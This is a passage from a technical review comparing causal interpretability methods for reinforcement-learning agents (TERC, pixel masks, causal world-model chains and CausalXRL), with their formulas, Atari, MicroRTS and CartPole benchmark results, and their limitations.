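An experimenter who can edit a game still has to decide which variables to edit, and MPIR is only one way to choose them. Four other methods also start from a trained agent and look for either the parts of the game that its actions depend on or the effects of those actions. Some need a table of named variables, one works on the raw screen, and one relies on human experts to choose the variables.

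### TERC: which inputs pass information to the action

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *TERC*, present the method closest to the Breakout study. An earlier version, *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the details. Its agents receive a short list of numbers instead of pixels, and the question is which of these numbers the agent needs. The score of an input X is

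Φ(X) = H(action | all the other inputs) − H(action | all inputs),

the number of bits about the action that an analyst loses by deleting X.

The name stands for "transfer entropy redundancy criterion", but the formula leaves out the action's own past, so it is a conditional mutual information. The direction is clear without that past, because the agent always reads its inputs before it acts. The set-up also rules out a hidden common cause. An agent without memory acts only on its inputs, so if its action probabilities differ between two situations that differ only in X, X must be responsible. For a fixed agent, a true score above zero therefore implies an arrow in the interventional sense. Wu and colleagues could not draw this conclusion in Breakout, where the DQN read pixels and the analysts chose the columns.

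However, the data come from training, while the agent is still changing. An input that the agent ignores could change over the same period as the agent's behavior and therefore score above zero, much as agents that had never met appeared to influence each other.

Copies of an input are a problem for any score of this kind. In one test, the inputs were six columns of 10,000 random bits, three of them copies of X₁, and the target was 1 whenever X₁, X₂ and X₃ were all equal. Without X₂, the target is uncertain only when X₁ and X₃ agree, which is half the time, so Φ(X₂) is 0.5 bits. As with transfer entropy, X₁ and its copies all score zero, so keeping only the inputs with positive scores would drop all four.

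An exact solution would check every combination of the rejected inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each added input. The practical version scores the inputs one at a time and deletes any that scores zero before computing the next score. It deletes three of the four identical columns and keeps the last, which scores 0.5 bits. In the test, TERC found a smallest sufficient set, while two older selection methods found no useful inputs.

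This shortcut is guaranteed to find the smallest set only if groups of inputs that can replace each other are the same size. The 2024 paper reports that all its test cases met this condition, but the invented ball-chasing agent would not, because a single column for the gap can replace the pair ball-x and paddle-x. The procedure keeps both positions if it checks the gap first, but keeps only the gap if it checks ball-x first, so the result for the same agent depends on the order of the columns.

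In practice, a neural network estimates the scores, and noise keeps them from being exactly zero. TERC therefore adds a column of random numbers and keeps only inputs that score clearly higher than this column over ten runs. In a guessing game designed as a test, the agent saw 25 or 50 whole numbers from 0 to 10 and had to guess a secret that depended on only three of them. The secret was three times the first of these, minus three times the second, plus the third. TERC picked out exactly these three. Permutation importance, a standard method that scrambles one input at a time and measures how much worse the predictions get, found only two of them when there were 25 numbers.

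Another test used Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. TERC kept the four real inputs and rejected three random ones. The scores also changed during training. In the first quarter, the actions depended only on how fast the pole was turning. Then the cart's position and speed became important, as the agent learned to avoid the edges of the track. By the end, the agent kept the cart near the middle, and its actions depended mostly on the pole's angle.

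The score for the cart's position would have fallen even if the agent had kept its old response to the edge, because an agent that never goes near the edge has few occasions to react to it. Testing whether the agent kept that response would require placing the cart near the edge.

Westphal and colleagues mainly want to give a new agent fewer inputs. In the later version, they report that this made decisions 2.6 times as fast in the guessing game with 50 numbers, but only 1.05 times as fast in Pendulum, which already has few inputs. Retraining shows that the chosen inputs are enough for some agent to learn the game, but not that the original agent used them.

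The difference matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One opponent retaliated only after four defections in a row. The best reply is to defect three times, cooperate once, then repeat, so an agent needs to remember three rounds. TERC correctly selected three of the nine rounds that the agent could see. But because play repeats every four rounds, the last round and the fifth-last are identical, and it is impossible to tell from such play which of them the agent reads.

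### Masks over the screen

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do without named variables. Their agents play Atari games from the last four frames and also have an internal memory. A second network, the discovery network, looks at the same frames and gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the frames by these numbers produces a dimmed screen, which goes to the agent. Training the discovery network minimises

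Σ γᵗ · [ change in action + α · change in estimated value ] − β · (total dimming),

where α and β are weights, and γ makes later steps count for less. The best mask hides as much of the screen as possible without changing what the agent does.

The agent first plays 10,000 stretches of 64 steps. The discovery network then trains on these recordings while the agent's weights stay fixed. The discovery network's first half is a frozen copy of the agent's image-processing layers, so only the second half is trained.

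Shi and colleagues derive this objective from Granger causality. They count a feature as a cause if the agent's actions come closer to the best possible ones with the feature than without it. The best possible actions are unknown, but a short argument from the triangle inequality shows that matching the agent's own actions on the undimmed image is enough. The resulting objective tests which pixels the agent can do without, which has little to do with whether one time series predicts another.

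To compare masks, they trained new agents that could see only the highlighted pixels. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Pixels chosen by | Enduro (car racing) | Seaquest (submarine) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' masks | 2,903 | 2,517 |
| Best older saliency map | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Gradient map | 819 | 836 |

These agents are new, so the table shows only that the masks preserve what an agent needs to play. More relevantly, the original agents scored on average at least as well when playing through the masks as with the full screen.

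They also blacked out important parts of selected frames. Blacking out parts of any one of the three older frames had little effect, while doing so to the newest frame did more harm. Play nearly collapsed when they blacked out parts of the newest three frames or of all four. The agents evidently combine information from several frames, probably to work out how things move, but part of the collapse may be a reaction to the unfamiliar black patches.

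This approach's main advantage is that it queries the network itself. In Pong, a record of play can't separate the ball from the opponent's paddle. But if an agent relied on the paddle, a mask that showed only the ball would change how the agent acts, and so the mask would fail.

The weakness is that the discovery network receives the whole screen before it selects what to hide. In principle, it could learn to leave visible whichever pixels push the agent towards the correct button, even if the agent normally relies on others. Good play through the mask would not reveal this. Moving a highlighted object and observing the agent's response would be a better check.

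The masks are also pictures rather than graphs, so a person still has to decide what a bright patch represents. Atrey and colleagues had warned against treating such pictures as explanations. Shi and colleagues call this advice contentious, objecting that Atrey and colleagues judge a map by whether it agrees with human inspection rather than by what the agent relies on. The objection is fair for some tests of saliency maps, but it doesn't apply to the Amidar experiment, which tested the maps against the agent's own behaviour.

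### From an action to its effects

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) explains an agent's action by what the agent wanted to happen, rather than by what it saw. From records of named variables, actions and rewards, the method learns how each variable depends on the variables and the action one step earlier. It draws an arrow if the source still helps predict the target once the other variables are known. Networks with attention then estimate how much each arrow contributes under a given action. To explain an action, the method follows the strongest arrows forward until they reach a reward. For Breakout, such a chain might be RIGHT → paddle-x → ball-x → bricks → reward.

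An earlier design by Madumal and colleagues (2020) required a fixed list of possible actions and a graph drawn by experts. As Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explain in *CausalXRL*, the 2023 method needs neither, but its independence tests are slow. In the worst case, the computing time grows as n^(k+2), where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the graph.

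A chain of this kind mostly describes the game. An agent that presses buttons at random would get much the same chain if it pressed RIGHT in the same situation. The chain shows why the press was useful, but it explains the agent's choice only if the agent pressed RIGHT for that reason, and a DQN's reward estimates don't include the steps leading to the reward.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) also look at influence from the action to the game, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. Their measure helps robots learn faster and isn't meant to explain them. It asks how much the action tells about an object's next state in one particular situation s:

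C(s) = I(action; next state of the object | situation = s).

A robot arm has no influence on a block until it can touch it. Breakout is similar, since no button affects the ball in mid-air. Suppose the ball is about to reach the edge of the paddle, so that RIGHT would save it and NOOP would lose it. If the agent chooses each action half the time, C(s) is 1 bit. If such moments make up 1% of the game and C(s) is zero otherwise, the average is 0.01 bits. A graph of the whole game might therefore show a very faint arrow or none, even though the action decides whether the ball is saved at those moments. Arrows into the action have the same problem, because an agent may ignore the ball when it is high and follow it closely when it is low.

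### CausalXRL: a graph for the whole game and one for each moment

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by drawing two kinds of graph. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build bases and barracks, and produce fighting units. The agent sees a 16-by-16 grid with 27 features per cell. Experts replace this grid with a few quantities that a player would talk about, such as the number of enemy barracks.

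1. Replay many games, and keep the steps at which at least one of the quantities changes.
2. Take a possible arrow from j to i. Fit a model that predicts the next change in i from j and all the remaining quantities. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, which also estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Compare the model's prediction for an average value of j with its prediction when j is one standard deviation higher.
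4. Draw the arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated differences have the same sign.
5. For a local graph, apply the same models to a single moment of the game and label each arrow with the estimated difference.

This requires one model for each pair of variables, so the number of models grows only with n².

The estimates are causal only if the chosen quantities include every common cause. That assumption is doubtful in a strategy game, because unit counts don't include the units' positions. Zhang and colleagues do include elapsed time, which guards against links between things that merely tend to happen at the same stage of the game.

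The published algorithm also leaves out the current value of i when it predicts the change in i. In Breakout, the ball bounces off the side walls, so a ball far to the right will soon move left. Without ball-x as an input, the model could use paddle-x instead, since the paddle is usually below the ball. The algorithm could then draw an edge from paddle-x to ball-x even when the ball is in mid-air.

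An example graph suggests that the method misses true arrows as well. In MicroRTS, only a base can produce workers, and only barracks can produce Heavy units. But when Zhang and colleagues tightened the criterion from 90% to their usual 95%, the graph lost the arrows from the blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units. A likely reason for losing the base arrow is that a side nearly always has exactly one base, so the data include few cases with a different number. At 99%, the graph also lost both arrows between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units. Zhang and colleagues use the same pair of arrows, in a local graph, as an example of a trade-off in the agent's production.

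### Four benchmarks and eight players

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs match the agents' behaviour by recording 200 episodes in each of four games and predicting the agent's actions from the variables with arrows pointing to the action. They also compared the time needed to build a graph. PC and FCI are standard causal discovery algorithms based on independence tests.

| | CartPole | LunarLander | PongDuel | MicroRTS-Lite |
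|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Accuracy, linear model | 88.5% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy, decision tree | 94.1% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CausalXRL | 91.4% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 86.0% |
| Seconds, PC | 1.7 | 12.6 | 23.2 | 20.9 |
| Seconds, FCI | 0.8 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Seconds, CausalXRL | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain in speed is clear, but the accuracies are harder to interpret because CausalXRL combines many trees and was compared with a linear model and a single tree. Many trees usually predict better than one, with or without a causal graph. The evaluation lacks a comparison with the same sum of trees given access to all the variables. It also covered only the steps where the graph had an arrow into the action. Even accurate predictions support the arrows only in the predictive sense.

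CausalXRL also makes a prediction from each cause alone and averages the results. This would work poorly for the ball-chasing agent, because neither position is much use without the other.

Eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years also predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS, sometimes with a local graph and sometimes with the earlier game states and scores for the importance of each feature. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. From these totals, each player seems to have answered one question in each condition. If so, four players did better with the graph and none did worse, which would happen one time in sixteen if the graph made no difference to those four. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

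One sample question was which friendly unit type would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. A player can read an answer directly off the graph.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the players gave the local graphs 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. The global graphs, which don't show the strength or sign of an arrow, got only 3.75 for containing enough information. The players weren't shown a deliberately wrong graph, so the ratings can't show whether they would have trusted a plausible but false one just as much.

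### How the methods compare

| Method | Variables named in advance? | Looks inside the network? | Checked by intervention on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPIR | Yes | No, only at behaviour | No |
| TERC | Yes, the agent's own inputs | No, only at behaviour | No, but new agents learned from the chosen inputs |
| Shi and colleagues' masks | No | Partly: reuses its image layers and feeds it altered screens | Yes, by hiding parts of the screen |
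| Yu and colleagues' chains | Yes | No, models the game | No test of why the agent chose the action |
| CausalXRL | Yes, chosen by experts | No, only at behaviour | One simulated example |

The example in the last row is a weak test. A local graph had an arrow from blue Heavy units to fewer red ones. Zhang and colleagues then made the agent produce more Heavy units, and one of these destroyed a red Heavy unit. This agrees with the arrow, but it is a single event, and the rules of the game alone make it likely.

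No method in the table combines named variables with systematic interventions on the agent. Even a modest ranking from MPIR or TERC would save work for an experimenter running such interventions. With 30 recorded variables besides the action, there are 30 possible arrows into the action and 435 pairs of variables that might act jointly, and few people would test them all.

### From arrows to an explanation

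A graph is most valuable when it contains an unexpected arrow. In Pong, an arrow from the opponent's paddle to the action would have pointed to a real weakness years before anyone hid that paddle. But a method can find such an arrow only if the record includes the unexpected cue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts vote on candidate variables and keep only the plausibly relevant ones, which tends to exclude such cues. Experts would probably have rejected the displayed score in Amidar, for example, even though it influenced the agent. It is safer to record everything on the screen, including things that shouldn't matter.

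Even a perfect graph would not show how the agent computes its action. Two Breakout agents could both have arrows from the ball and the paddle to the action, even if one moves towards the ball's current position and the other works out where the ball will land and goes there. If somebody reversed the ball's sideways motion in the recent frames but left its current position unchanged, the first agent would move as before and the second would head for a new landing point. To see how the second agent finds that point, one would have to examine the numbers inside its network. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs model behaviour and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

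Goals are missing too. The arrow ball-x → action fits an agent that tries to keep the ball in play, break bricks or score points. In ordinary Breakout, these aims nearly always require the same button press. An arrow from reward to action would not show which aim the agent has, because a DQN that has finished training receives only the screen, not the reward. Such an arrow would have to reflect something visible, such as the displayed score or the ball's bounce off a brick. To tell these aims apart, an analyst needs situations in which they conflict, for example one where the only way to hit a valuable brick is a shot that risks losing the ball.
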